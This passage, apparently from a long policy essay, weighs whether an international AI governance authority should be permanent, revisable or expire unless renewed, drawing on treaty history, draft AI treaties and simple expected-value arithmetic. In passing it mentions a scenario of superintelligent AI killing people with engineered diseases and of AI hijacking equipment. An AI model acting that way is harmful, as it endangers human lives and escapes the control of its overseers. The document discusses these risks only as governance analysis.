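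People disagree about what the other measures should be. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems.

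A permanent authority could cope with all this if it were free to rewrite its own technical rules. Competent staff would then lower the limit or replace it with something better.

The aging threshold is therefore a strong argument against fixing technical details forever, but a much weaker one against making the authority permanent. Errors are more serious when the staff wouldn't recognize them or the mandate wouldn't let the staff fix them. If the founders told the authority to stop large training runs, and the danger later came from thousands of small systems working together, the authority could follow its instructions perfectly without protecting anyone.

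### The correctives that would be missing

Bostrom lists several processes that limit the damage when one country among many fails, but none of them would work on a bad singleton. Other states may overtake the failing country or intervene. Its people may emigrate, technology and science from abroad may filter in, and more successful societies may inspire its reformers.

Suppose one country wrongly bans a safe kind of AI that could design new medicines. Foreign drug companies overtake its own, and some of its scientists move abroad. The new medicines reach its hospitals anyway, or its voters notice that people elsewhere are recovering from diseases that still kill people at home. Foreign governments might also press it to lift the ban. If a world authority imposed the same ban, nobody would develop the medicines, so nobody would know what the ban had prevented.

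But the same processes can also undo a good rule. If the banned AI is dangerous, a country that allows it may still get richer for a few years and attract the best scientists, and its neighbors may copy it. Competition corrects a mistake only if the harm shows up in time and someone survives to learn from it. The loss of these processes is therefore a strong objection to an authority that is too cautious, but a weaker objection to one that is too permissive, because even many separate countries couldn't learn from a disaster that killed everyone.

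Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it to reduce the problem. An AI authority could similarly let a few regions try disputed uses of AI under close inspection. This would be reasonable for medical software but not for experiments that might kill everyone.

### Popper's test

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that political theorists from Plato to Marx had asked the wrong question, which was who should rule. In *The open society and its enemies revisited*, Popper (1988) asks instead how to set up a state so that people can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed.

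Popper defended majority votes as the best method yet invented for dismissing a government before it does too much harm. He didn't claim that voters are usually right. The Athenians knew that a popular vote could give a leader tyrannical powers, and Popper considered it hard, if not impossible, to write a constitution that guards against mistakes. He also objected to benevolent dictators, who he wrote would rob everybody else of their responsibility.

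A permanent authority fails this test badly. People can at least overthrow an ordinary dictator with bloodshed, but no uprising could remove the authority.

A defender could reply that Popper was talking about rulers rather than institutions. British voters can dismiss a government without abolishing Parliament, and the world could likewise elect new directors for a permanent authority. That would help if the directors were incompetent, but not if the mandate was wrong and the new directors had to follow it too.

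Popper did want to put the rule of law that lets people dismiss their government beyond the reach of any majority, so he accepted some permanence. But he wanted it to protect people's power to remove their rulers, which a permanent authority would take away.

Popper's method has a weakness in preventing rare disasters. It relies on voters who have lived under a government and felt the results, but they can't feel a catastrophe that an AI authority has prevented.

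### Keeping options open

If people are likely to be wrong about important things, they have a reason to put off decisions they can't reverse. In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes that humanity first reach existential security and then begin the Long Reflection, a long period spent working out what kind of future would be best. People could act without a final answer, but they should be confident of the general direction before each step that might be irreversible.

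MacAskill imagines ten billion people debating these questions for 10,000 years. He compares this to a person thinking for a few minutes before choosing a career, since civilization could last for billions of years. Ord suggests "centuries (or more)", according to the EA Forum's entry *Long reflection*. *For A Deep Reflection* argues that AI might help people make more progress in a few years than they could otherwise make in 1,000.

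For now, MacAskill wants to lock in as little as possible, and he would not lock in even a particular method of moral reasoning. He would support things that seem good on almost any moral view, such as more knowledge, more empathy and more time. He thinks it would be reckless to tell a superintelligent AI to figure out what is right and then do it.

A permanent world authority is close to what MacAskill wants to avoid. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, a review of his book, gives the founding of a world government as an example of value lock-in, an event that makes one set of values last for an extremely long time. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), MacAskill says it would be better to remove the risk of lock-in altogether, but that if some lock-in is inevitable, it should at least favor open-minded values. Forethought's *How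 to Make the Future Better* (2025) favors explicitly temporary arrangements for decisions that nobody is yet wise enough to make, and suggests that how to govern an international AGI project might be one of them.

Some people expect less from reflection. On his podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked MacAskill whether today's relatively good values might be partly luck, in which case another 1,000 years of change could make them worse. MacAskill answered that good arguments influence what people believe, but conceded that the influence is weak. A reader of *For A Deep Reflection* objected that long chains of reasoning go wrong unless people test them in practice.

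In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Robin Hanson argues that a central power strong enough to hold back change and limit competition while everybody reflects could itself lock in a set of values. MacAskill partly acknowledges this problem. His "lock-in paradox" is that people have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. The long reflection might therefore need a strong authority to protect it, but that authority would defeat the purpose if it couldn't change when people reached their conclusions.

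### What the option to revise is worth

Some simple algebra shows when it is worth accepting weaker protection in order to be able to correct mistakes. Let p be the probability that the first mandate is right, and V the value of the outcome if it is. If the mandate is wrong and nobody can correct it, the outcome is worth B. If people do correct it, the outcome is worth R, which is better than B but may be worse than V because of the harm done in the meantime. Finally, let k be the cost of the revisable body's weaker protection. The expected values are:

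- permanent body: pV + (1 − p)B
- revisable body: pV + (1 − p)R − k

The term pV appears in both, so it cancels. The revisable body is better when (1 − p)(R − B) is greater than k, meaning that the chance of a mistake, multiplied by how much correcting it would help, exceeds the loss from weaker protection.

Suppose the mandate has an 80% chance of being right, and let V = 100, R = 70 and B = 10. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them.

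| | Mandate right (80%) | Mandate wrong (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 100 | 10 | 82 |
| Revisable, k = 5 | 95 | 65 | 89 |
| Revisable, k = 15 | 85 | 55 | 79 |

The two bodies are equally good when k = 12. The revisable one is better if the chance of a mistake is more than 1 in 12 when k is 5, or more than 1 in 4 when k is 15.

The result depends heavily on how bad an uncorrected mistake would be. An authority that needlessly blocked some useful software forever might still leave a world worth 60. The permanent body would then score 92 and outscore the revisable one even if k were only 5.

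The formula also assumes that people always notice a mistake and fix it. If they do so only half the time, the benefit of being able to revise falls from 12 to 6. Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes, makes a related criticism of option-value arguments in general. He argues that most of the worst outcomes are already unlikely if careful, well-meaning people control the future, and that bad futures come mainly from cases where such people are not in control and things pass a point of no return. The right to revise a mandate does little good if the people who hold it won't admit a mistake.

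People might also mistakenly change a mandate that was right. This risk is part of k. If there is a 5% chance that people ruin a good mandate, and the outcome is then worth 10 instead of 100, this alone lowers the expected value by 0.8 × 0.05 × 90, or 3.6.

A mandate that is right today can become wrong as the world changes, so a mistake becomes more likely over time. If the chance of this is 5% each century, a mandate that starts out right has about a 60% chance of still being right after 1,000 years. But k also grows over time, because each century of weaker protection adds another chance of disaster.

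### Extinction closes every option too

The best reply in defense of a permanent authority is that extinction is also irreversible. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) gives extinction as an example of a lock-in event because it settles the future for good. MacAskill himself argues for preventing extinction because doing so keeps options open, and he wants to reduce the risk almost to zero before the long reflection begins. So accepting weaker protection against extinction isn't necessarily the cautious choice.

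The example can also show how much extra extinction risk would outweigh the benefit of being able to correct mistakes. Suppose extinction is worth 0 and the revisable body's only disadvantage is that it makes extinction more likely. Without that disadvantage, it would be worth 94, compared with 82 for the permanent body. An added extinction risk of about 13% would eliminate its lead. If an uncorrected mistake left a world worth 60 instead of 10, about 2% would be enough. Someone who thinks a revisable body would be much more likely to let everyone die can agree with Popper about bad rulers and still want a permanent one.

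Opponents of permanence can answer that people don't have to decide everything at the start. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that an institution can become more stable gradually, as its founders learn more and grow more confident of their values. People could start with a removable authority and make it permanent later, a step they could never reverse. But waiting works only if the removable authority keeps them alive long enough to decide and governments are still willing to cooperate by then.

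*AGI and Lock-in* also suggests that it might be good for an institution to resist all change except from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. If a vote could rewrite the authority's mandate but not abolish it, people could correct many of the founders' mistakes without ever losing the authority's protection, as long as the authority obeyed the vote.

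## The view that no standing world authority is needed

Whether people should be able to abolish a world authority matters only if they need one. Some writers doubt there will ever be a technology that only such a body could contain. Others agree that the danger is real but would rather make civilization harder to destroy, or tie states together so that none can act alone. Most of these writers would still accept some international institutions.

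### Are small groups becoming more destructive?

Bostrom's Type-1 danger is a weapon that a handful of people could use to devastate civilization. If the world were moving toward such a weapon, one might expect small groups to do more damage over time. In a 2018 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson noted that many people in the technology world believe this is happening, through guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking and financial crashes, but said he had yet to see anyone show the trend in data for any of them.

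He later added a remark by the researcher Anders Sandberg, whose index of weapon lethality rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. Per dollar, though, nuclear weapons were about as lethal as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed big support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage small groups can do. One commenter objected that someone who steals a weapon doesn't pay what it cost to build.

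A defender of Bostrom's hypothesis can answer that the record would look flat until a sudden discovery. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide, which puts fires out, and sands made of magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. Nobody there has ever seen a fire, but a chemist who produced a little oxygen and an intense spark could ignite the sand. The magnesium would burn hot enough to break down the carbon dioxide, which would release more oxygen and spread the fire. Nielsen hasn't done the detailed calculations, but on such a planet, nobody could have predicted the danger from centuries of crime statistics.

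The problem with this answer is that if the lack of a catastrophe so far can't count against the hypothesis, it is hard to see what evidence could. Nielsen concedes that the hypothesis isn't testable in the usual sense. Sandberg's finding may also not hold for much longer, since AI that could do the work of a big support team would remove the obstacle he identified.

Hanson also worries about basing policy on extreme cases. People can imagine unlikely disasters from too little governance and others from too much, and weighing one kind against the other is very hard. Bostrom says almost nothing in his paper about the downsides of global governance, on the grounds that they are well known. Hanson thinks researchers should look for unfamiliar downsides as well as unfamiliar benefits. He doesn't conclude that governance should be weak, and he would make improving it a priority.

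### Friendly worlds and fragile ones

Nielsen's "Friendly World Hypothesis" is roughly the opposite of Bostrom's hypothesis. It holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to reach capabilities that make its own end nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as weak as they are now. Nielsen treats the two hypotheses as opposite ends of a range. He implicitly believed the friendly one for most of his life but now takes Bostrom's seriously.

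Another point in his notes supports the critics more: how dangerous a technology is depends on what surrounds it. Fire is less dangerous where there are flame-retardant materials, fire engines and safety laws. Whether a new molecule can start a pandemic depends partly on how well people's immune systems can make antibodies against it. So an invention might be a black ball in one world and a gray one in another, and people can change the conditions that make the difference without having to catch every attacker.

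Surroundings can also increase the risk. David Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), argues that even harmless inventions can accumulate until they cause civilization to collapse. Small risks add up across the parts of a system, as they do over centuries. A system that needs all 100 of its parts, each with an independent 1% chance of failing, has about a 63% chance of failing.

Real systems are often worse, because their parts share hidden weak points. When the 2011 tsunami shut down a Japanese factory, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from it. Companies also spend too little on preventing such failures, because a company that collapses can lose only what it has, and the people who depended on it bear their own losses.

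Manheim suggests that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, a shock big enough to cause complete collapse will become almost certain. He says this wouldn't hold if, for example, weak points became easy to find. Policing can't prevent such a collapse, because nobody is plotting it. He recommends investing in technologies that make systems more resilient.

His reasoning could also apply to a world authority, since a single body on which everyone's safety depends is a shared weak point. But he thinks effective global governance would help, and a defender of such an authority could add that somebody has to make companies pay for resilience.

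### Looking inside the urn

In Bostrom's urn metaphor, inventors draw new technologies without looking. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a comment for the journal Global Policy, thinks they could look first. Finding one broken part among a car's tens of thousands seems hopeless to a novice, but a good mechanic has a mental map of which parts do what. Ćirković wants researchers to draw a similar map of possible technologies, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, so that people can find the black balls and leave them in the urn.

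A map of the worst weapons would also help anyone who wanted such a weapon. Nielsen observes that early warnings about AI seem to have inspired several power-oriented people to start what are now the leading AI companies. Someone would also still have to stop people from developing the weapons the map identified.

Ćirković also thinks totalitarianism radicalizes many of the "apocalyptic residual", the few people who would destroy civilization if they could. His example is Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If he is right, a world surveillance system that slid toward totalitarianism would create more of the people it was meant to catch.

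A novel can't show how large this effect is. Bostrom's arithmetic suggests it might be small, because if halving the number of would-be destroyers cuts the risk by only 5% or 10%, doubling their number should raise the risk by a similar amount. Ćirković presents both ideas as additions to Bostrom's proposals and accepts that in an unlucky enough world, something like the High-tech Panopticon could be necessary.

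### Binding states to one another

The political scientist Daniel Deudney accepts that independent states with nuclear arsenals will eventually cause a catastrophe, but he fears that a world state would become a despotism. In *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* (2024), he recalls that early supporters of a world state also saw this danger and proposed many checks and balances, none of which seemed strong enough to rely on. He would avoid the problem by having countries give up, in stages, their ability to start a nuclear war, without creating a world state or transferring that ability to anyone else.

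They would end up in a union with these rules:

- No member may have nuclear weapons ready for use. Nor may the union, whose own institutions would have almost no armed force.
- Members keep the means to rebuild weapons, at heavily defended sites that are alike in every country and that they all monitor.
- More than one authority has to approve any use of a nuclear weapon.
- Leaders who break the rules face criminal charges as individuals.
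- Members may withdraw.

Much of the protection comes from the second rule, because a government that decided to cheat would first have to rebuild its weapons, which would give the others time to notice and start rebuilding theirs. The materials also make cheating easier to notice, because uranium and plutonium suitable for bombs give off detectable radiation, and the world's entire stock would roughly fill a high school gymnasium. Deudney also suggests that leaders might periodically watch a real nuclear explosion from as close as is safe, so that they don't forget what the rules are for.

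This is still a kind of government. In an interview, *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future* (2016), Deudney distinguishes world government, which can consist of authoritative mutual restraints, from a world state, which has central power. He calls an order between anarchy and hierarchy a "negarchy", and *The Philadelphian system* (1995) gives the American Union from 1787 to 1861 as an example. The example is not very reassuring, since that period ended with states seceding and a civil war.

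Campbell Craig, in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, replies that a union without a monopoly of force couldn't make a nuclear power obey. He thinks governments won't disarm on those terms. In 1946, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff thought even a "99% guarantee" against Soviet cheating wasn't good enough. Craig also expects illiberal nuclear powers to reject the union as American domination under another name. But his alternative is a world state that owns all the nuclear weapons, and he admits that countries would refuse that too if one country dominated it.

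Deudney's rules are harder to apply to AI, because a trained model is a file that people can copy, and it doesn't give off radiation. The chips that run it are easier to control. In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes a lock that would let industrial AI chips run only if they received new signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one with no military ties. The same signatures would unlock every chip, so nobody could shut down a rival's chips and keep their own running. The lock's purpose would be to let the world cut its computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Buterin would turn to it only if he were convinced that legal liability was too weak.

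The lock has an advantage over inspectors if the institutions behind it fail, because the chips would stop if one of the three bodies dissolved, whereas dangerous projects can resume when inspectors stop work. But each body could threaten to halt the world's AI to get its way. Somebody would also have to prevent manufacturers from making chips without the lock, possibly forever.

### Making defense cheaper than attack

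Buterin puts more hope in defensive technology. His term "d/acc" stands for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. The idea overlaps with Bostrom's principle of differential technological development, which is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, it helps to have protective technologies before the dangerous ones, such as a vaccine before the virus.

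Buterin adds that the defenses shouldn't depend on a central power, because the danger often comes from the center. He points out that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid is airborne.

Bostrom agrees that a vulnerability closes once people can afford an adequate defense. Buterin shows how this could work for pandemics in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), his reply to a scenario in which a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone with engineered diseases. An epidemic grows only if each infected person infects more than one other on average. In a population without immunity, a person with measles infects about 15 others. Buterin guesses that better air filtering and ventilation could divide that number by 4, instant tests that tell people to stay home by 3, and stronger immune defenses in the airways by 1.5. Together they would divide it by 18, so each case of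 measles would cause about 0.8 new ones and the outbreak would die out. If people ignored the tests, each case would still cause 2.5 new ones.

This defensive approach can work without anyone identifying the attacker or watching what people do at home. Buterin calls it "armor the sheep", in contrast to hunting down all the wolves.

Buterin expects defenders to win in cybersecurity as well. An attacker with a superhuman bug-finding AI would find many flaws in today's software. But if developers had an equally good AI, they could find and fix the flaws before release. He supports this with a chart of falling bug rates from an AI-generated survey, and acknowledges that he is more optimistic than most experts.

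These arguments are about who wins in the end, not who has the advantage now. Attackers could have the advantage during the transition, especially in biology. Kevin Esvelt's result suggests that making an open AI model more helpful with pandemic agents costs a few hundred dollars, while defenders have to install air filters in millions of buildings.

Somebody also has to pay for the filters. Nielsen says markets supply too little safety when most of the benefit goes to other people, and that neither Bostrom nor Buterin solves this problem. Nielsen suggests taxing AI companies for the harm they do. Buterin has proposed making the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks liable for the resulting damage, which would give them a reason to secure it.

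Buterin says defense is also unrealistic in worlds where a single actor has a huge lead in AI. He therefore wants capable AI to spread widely, which would also put it in the hands of more potential attackers. The benefit outweighs that risk only if the defenses work. By his reasoning, giving a world authority a monopoly on advanced AI would not be worth the risk, because nobody could defend themselves if it turned on them.

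### What would prove this view wrong

The case for doing without a standing authority would fail if a technology met three conditions at once: it was lasting, a single actor could use it to devastate civilization, and no defense against it existed. Nuclear weapons have lasted for eighty years and may never have an adequate defense, but only states have managed to build them, and states can deter or bind one another. One person might be able to release an engineered virus, but filters and vaccines could stop it. Bostrom's hypothetical "easy nukes", which individuals could build, would meet all three conditions if no affordable defense ever appeared.

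A superintelligent AI far ahead of all others might meet them too, judging by what Buterin says about huge leads, but he thinks people can still prevent such a lead. People have much less reason to trust in defense if they expect AI to improve so fast that the first system to pull ahead stays ahead.

How long a danger lasts matters as much as whether it ends. Buterin thinks superintelligent AI would be less risky in ten years than in three, and less risky still in thirty, because people would have more time to prepare. He favors a treaty on the most advanced AI hardware to help give them that time. If a weapon arrives thirty years before the defense against it, people will need some other protection only for those thirty years.

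## The middle view: an authority that expires unless renewed

Planning for a danger is hard when nobody knows beforehand whether it will last thirty years or three hundred. If the authority had a fixed term, its founders would have less need to guess how long the danger will last, because the governments in power when the term ended would decide whether they still needed the authority.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

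Thomas Jefferson wanted every law and constitution to expire in this way. In his *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison (1789)*, he argued that one generation has no right to bind another, because the earth belongs to the living. Using mortality tables, he calculated that half of the adults alive on any given day would be dead in about nineteen years. By then, the people who had agreed to a law might no longer be a majority.

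Jefferson also explained why a right to repeal bad laws isn't enough. In a passage printed in *Jefferson and Madison Letters* (2025), he complains that people "cannot assemble themselves", that their representation is unequal, and that factions and bribery corrupt the bodies that would have to vote for repeal. If a law expires on its own, no one has to overcome these obstacles to end it.

In his reply of February 1790, which the University of Chicago Press has published online, Madison doubted that the doctrine fits "the course of human affairs". He feared that a government with an expiry date would never gain the respect that people give old institutions, and that each revision would create new factions. He also worried that if people failed to agree in time, they might have no government at all. This last worry is probably the most serious for an AI authority.

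### Learning from a trial period

Jefferson's argument was about rights, but the political scientist Barbara Koremenos gives a more practical one in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001). States often have to decide whether to sign a treaty without knowing who will gain most from it, and they may refuse for fear of getting stuck with a bad deal. A limited term lets them try the treaty, see how the gains and losses fall, and then renegotiate.

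A longer trial means less frequent renegotiation, which is burdensome. Because results vary by chance, a very short trial may also teach states little. But the less states know at the start, the more they benefit from reconsidering the agreement.

Her main example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union proposed a treaty with no end date. Italy and West Germany, which would have to forgo nuclear weapons without knowing how this might harm them, wanted a limited term. The negotiators settled on 25 years, followed by a conference to decide what came next.

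Governments that joined an AI authority would face a lot of this uncertainty. They wouldn't know how much the inspections would cost, whether inspectors would leak trade secrets, or which countries would lose the most business. Ten years of experience would answer many of these questions. It would help much less in judging whether the authority had prevented a catastrophe, since one might have been unlikely in those years anyway.

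### Who holds the veto

An authority can end unless its members renew it, or continue unless they end it. If the members can't agree, the default decides what happens:

| | If everyone must agree to change the default | If two-thirds must agree |
|---|---|---|
| **Ends unless renewed** | Any one member can end it | Just over a third can end it |
| **Continues unless ended** | Any one member can save it | Just over a third can save it |

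If a simple majority is enough, the default hardly matters unless the vote is tied or many members stay away.

Neither continuing by default nor expiring by default is safer in every case. If a harmful authority continues until everyone agrees to end it, its director needs only one loyal government to stay in power. But one hostile government can end a useful authority that needs everyone's consent to continue, as Russia did in 2017 when it vetoed the renewal of the team investigating chemical weapons in Syria.

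Under international law, treaties generally continue by default. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) quotes the rule that a treaty can end by its own terms or at any time "by consent of all the parties". If a treaty has no terms for ending or leaving, a single member can therefore usually keep it in force by refusing consent.

But negotiators can write other rules. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size and number of warships, was to continue after 1936 unless a member gave two years' notice, which would end it for all members. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended on the last day of 1936.

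The 2015 Iran nuclear deal used the default even more cleverly. The UN Security Council lifted its sanctions on Iran, but if any party to the deal complained that Iran was breaking it, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China couldn't use their own vetoes to protect Iran. An AI authority's emergency powers could similarly lapse, or its inspections resume, unless states voted otherwise.

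### How earlier deadlines turned out

The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and its members met in 1995 to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Either choice required only a majority, and in May they extended it indefinitely without a vote. In return, the countries without nuclear weapons got several promises, including a ban on nuclear tests by 1996 and efforts to create a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. Negotiators finished the test ban in 1996, but it has never come into force, and the Middle East still has no such zone. By agreeing to the indefinite extension, the countries without nuclear weapons had given up their best source of leverage, the chance to withhold another extension.

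A 50-year treaty created the European Coal and Steel Community, which put the coal and steel industries of France, West Germany and four neighbors under joint control. The treaty expired on schedule in July 2002 without causing any trouble, because the European Community took over the organization's remaining work and money. The same six countries had founded the European Economic Community in 1957 with no time limit.

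The UN Security Council sent peacekeepers to Cyprus in March 1964 for three months, and has renewed the mission for more than sixty years. It sent a force to Lebanon in 1978 for six months, and did not decide to end that mission until August 2025, when it approved a final extension to December 31, 2026.

A smaller UN mission, meant to stop the Yugoslav wars from spreading to Macedonia, ended much more abruptly. In February 1999, China vetoed its renewal a few weeks after Macedonia established diplomatic relations with Taiwan. China said Macedonia no longer needed the mission, but fighting broke out there two years later.

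Deadlines have also disrupted nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty expired in December 2009. Its replacement, New START, came into force 14 months later, and in the meantime neither side could carry out treaty inspections. New START had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years. The two governments agreed to the extension in February 2021, two days before the treaty was due to expire. As Finke recounts, Russia later suspended its participation, accusing the United States of breaking the rules. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, with no successor in place.

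The Iran deal collapsed before most of its deadlines arrived. It limited Iran's centrifuges for ten years and its enrichment of uranium for fifteen. President Trump cited these expiry dates as one reason for leaving the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. In August 2025, Britain, France and Germany started the process of restoring UN sanctions, less than two months before their right to do so was due to expire. The sanctions returned in September, although Iran, Russia and China refused to recognize them. A time limit can therefore weaken an agreement long before the limit is reached, because opponents can argue that the protection is only temporary.

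Expiry did little harm when a successor was ready, as with coal and steel. It did more harm when renewal depended on a few rivals whose relations had worsened. An AI authority would depend heavily on the United States and China, so New START is the more worrying comparison.

### An interim arrangement modeled on Intelsat

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) applies the idea of a limited term to a project that builds AI rather than one that only restricts it. It considers how the first project to build AGI could become a world government without anyone planning it. AGI might quickly lead to superintelligence, and the project could then automate most of the economy, disarm every army and stop others from building a rival system.

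If this could happen, Forethought thinks it becomes more desirable for several democratic countries to run the project under an explicitly interim arrangement. They would make a binding agreement to renegotiate the arrangement after a certain number of years, when they had thought more about world government and had advanced AI to help them design it. Forethought holds this view weakly and doesn't claim that an interim arrangement is best all things considered.

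The model is Intelsat, the international organization that set up the first global communications satellite system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States wanted a quick agreement in 1964, while it was ahead in the technology. Its allies accepted terms that gave it about 60% of the votes, and an American company managed the system. In exchange, the United States promised to negotiate a permanent agreement later, and it expected that agreement to favor it less.

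The text of the deal is in the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). It set out a timetable:

1. By January 1, 1969 at the latest, Intelsat's governing committee had to recommend permanent arrangements, in a report that represented "all shades of opinion".
2. Within three months of the report, the United States had to call a conference to discuss it.
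3. Members would try to have the new arrangements in force by January 1, 1970.

The conference opened on time in February 1969, but the members didn't agree on a text until May 1971, and the new agreements came into force only in February 1973. There was no gap, because the interim agreement was to remain in force until the new ones replaced it. The renegotiated terms capped the American share of the votes at 40%, and Intelsat took over management from the American company by 1979.

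Intelsat continued until its members replaced it, rather than expiring unless renewed. The United States gave up much of its control even though this default favored it. That is encouraging, but the United States also wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and a government that controlled superintelligence would be giving up far more than control over telephone calls and television.

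Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI". Its members would have to make permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner. The draft doesn't specify what would happen if they missed that deadline. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, on which votes depend. Amending the treaty would take two-thirds of the votes, so the other members couldn't change it without American consent.

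The partner countries might also be in a much weaker position by the time they renegotiated. In 1969 America's partners could threaten to build their own satellites one day. Five years after AGI, a country that had taken over the project might not need partners. Forethought suggests protecting them by giving the leaders of every founding country a switch that can shut down the project's data centers, and by splitting the encrypted models so that no country can use them alone. The promise to renegotiate would depend heavily on these safeguards.

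### What the draft AI treaties say

Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft AI treaty, would ban training AI systems above a set amount of computing power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a much more detailed ban written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks superintelligence would probably cause human extinction. A similar text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a 2025 book that makes the same argument. Finke recommends terms for a treaty but doesn't draft a full one.

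| Proposal | Duration | Regular review | Notice needed to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | No end date | Every year | 6 months |
| Scher and colleagues | Unlimited | Every 3 years | 12 months |
| If Anyone Builds It | Unlimited | Every 3 years | 12 months |
| Forethought | Interim, until 5 years after AGI or 2045 | None before then | Not specified |
| Finke | 5 years, with a possible 2 more | At the end of the term | 4 months |

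Three of the five would last indefinitely. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a pause of about five years might greatly reduce the risk, but they doubt it would be long enough to learn how to make superintelligence safe. They want the restrictions to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. One sign of this might be a safety research field with years of success. Their agreement allows for a long halt, which world leaders could shorten if they later decided less time was enough.

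The authority could still be removed. All the proposals except Forethought's let a country leave if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests, as do the Non-Proliferation Treaty and several other arms treaties. Under the MIRI draft, though, a country that left would have to give up or disable every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If it then tried to build superintelligence, other countries could respond with sanctions, sabotage or military strikes. It is unclear whether anyone would enforce these terms against the United States or China.

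The MIRI draft does put short time limits on emergency powers. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the head of the agreement's technical body could change important thresholds immediately, but the changes would lapse after thirty days unless the governing council approved them. The council would initially consist of the United States and China and decide by consensus, so either country could end a change by refusing to approve it.

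Finke based the four months' notice on how quickly a data center can be built. A country outside the agreement might suddenly get enough chips to catch up and start building one. The fastest such project so far took around four months, so members need to be able to leave within that time if they want to stay ahead. If no outsider could realistically build frontier AI, Finke would drop the right to withdraw.

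In a survey of earlier treaties on weapons and the environment, Finke found none that defined a successful outcome that would end the treaty. An AI treaty could end when members met such a condition instead of on a fixed date. Its duration would then better match that of the danger, but members might argue about whether they had met the condition. They could also manipulate some conditions. For instance, if the treaty ended after a certain period without serious AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep it could cause one.

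Finke therefore recommends a compromise. The limits on AI would start at once, and a new organization would have five years to propose conditions for relaxing them. If members couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it.

*Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports a proposal that Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, made in September. Framework conventions often settle principles and institutions first and leave binding limits until later, as states did when they began to protect the ozone layer in 1985. Finke would set binding limits first for AI because it is advancing much faster.

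### The arithmetic of renewal

The risk of failure accumulates over successive renewals, just as risk per century accumulates over centuries. If each renewal has a chance f of failing, an authority's chance of surviving n of them is (1 − f)^n. An authority that needs renewal every 10 years faces ten in a century, counting the one due in year 100. If each has a 5% chance of failing, the authority has a 60% chance of surviving them all. If it needs renewal every 25 years, it faces four, and its chance rises to 81%.

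| Length of term | Renewals in a century | 1% chance of failure each time | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100 | 37% | 0.6% | less than 0.01% |
| 10 years | 10 | 90% | 60% | 35% |
| 25 years | 4 | 96% | 81% | 66% |
| 50 years | 2 | 98% | 90% | 81% |

If an authority has a 5% chance of failure each term, it lasts 20 terms on average. That is 200 years with 10-year terms and 500 years with 25-year terms.

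But the chance that a renewal fails probably varies with the length of the term. If that chance were 5% each time, the Cyprus mission would have had less than a 1% chance of surviving a hundred renewals, and it has survived more than that. Governments may find it easier to renew something for six months, because little has changed since the last vote and they can soon vote again.

A longer term also gives relations between members more time to sour. If renewal has a 5% chance of failing after a 10-year term but about a 12% chance after a 25-year term, the authority has a 60% chance of surviving the century either way. Longer terms help only if the deadlines themselves create some of the risk.

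The cost of a longer term is that a bad authority lasts longer. Suppose the authority goes bad at a random moment, and from then on members refuse to renew it half the time. They will be rid of it after 15 years on average if the terms are 10 years long, but only after 37.5 years if the terms are 25 years long. (This assumes that the authority obeys a vote to close it, which one with enough surveillance and force might not do.)

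A deadline is useful to the extent that members are more likely to refuse to renew a bad authority than a good one. The record isn't very reassuring. Renewing the UN mission in Cyprus became a habit, and the one in Macedonia ended soon after a quarrel about Taiwan.

### Trouble at the deadline

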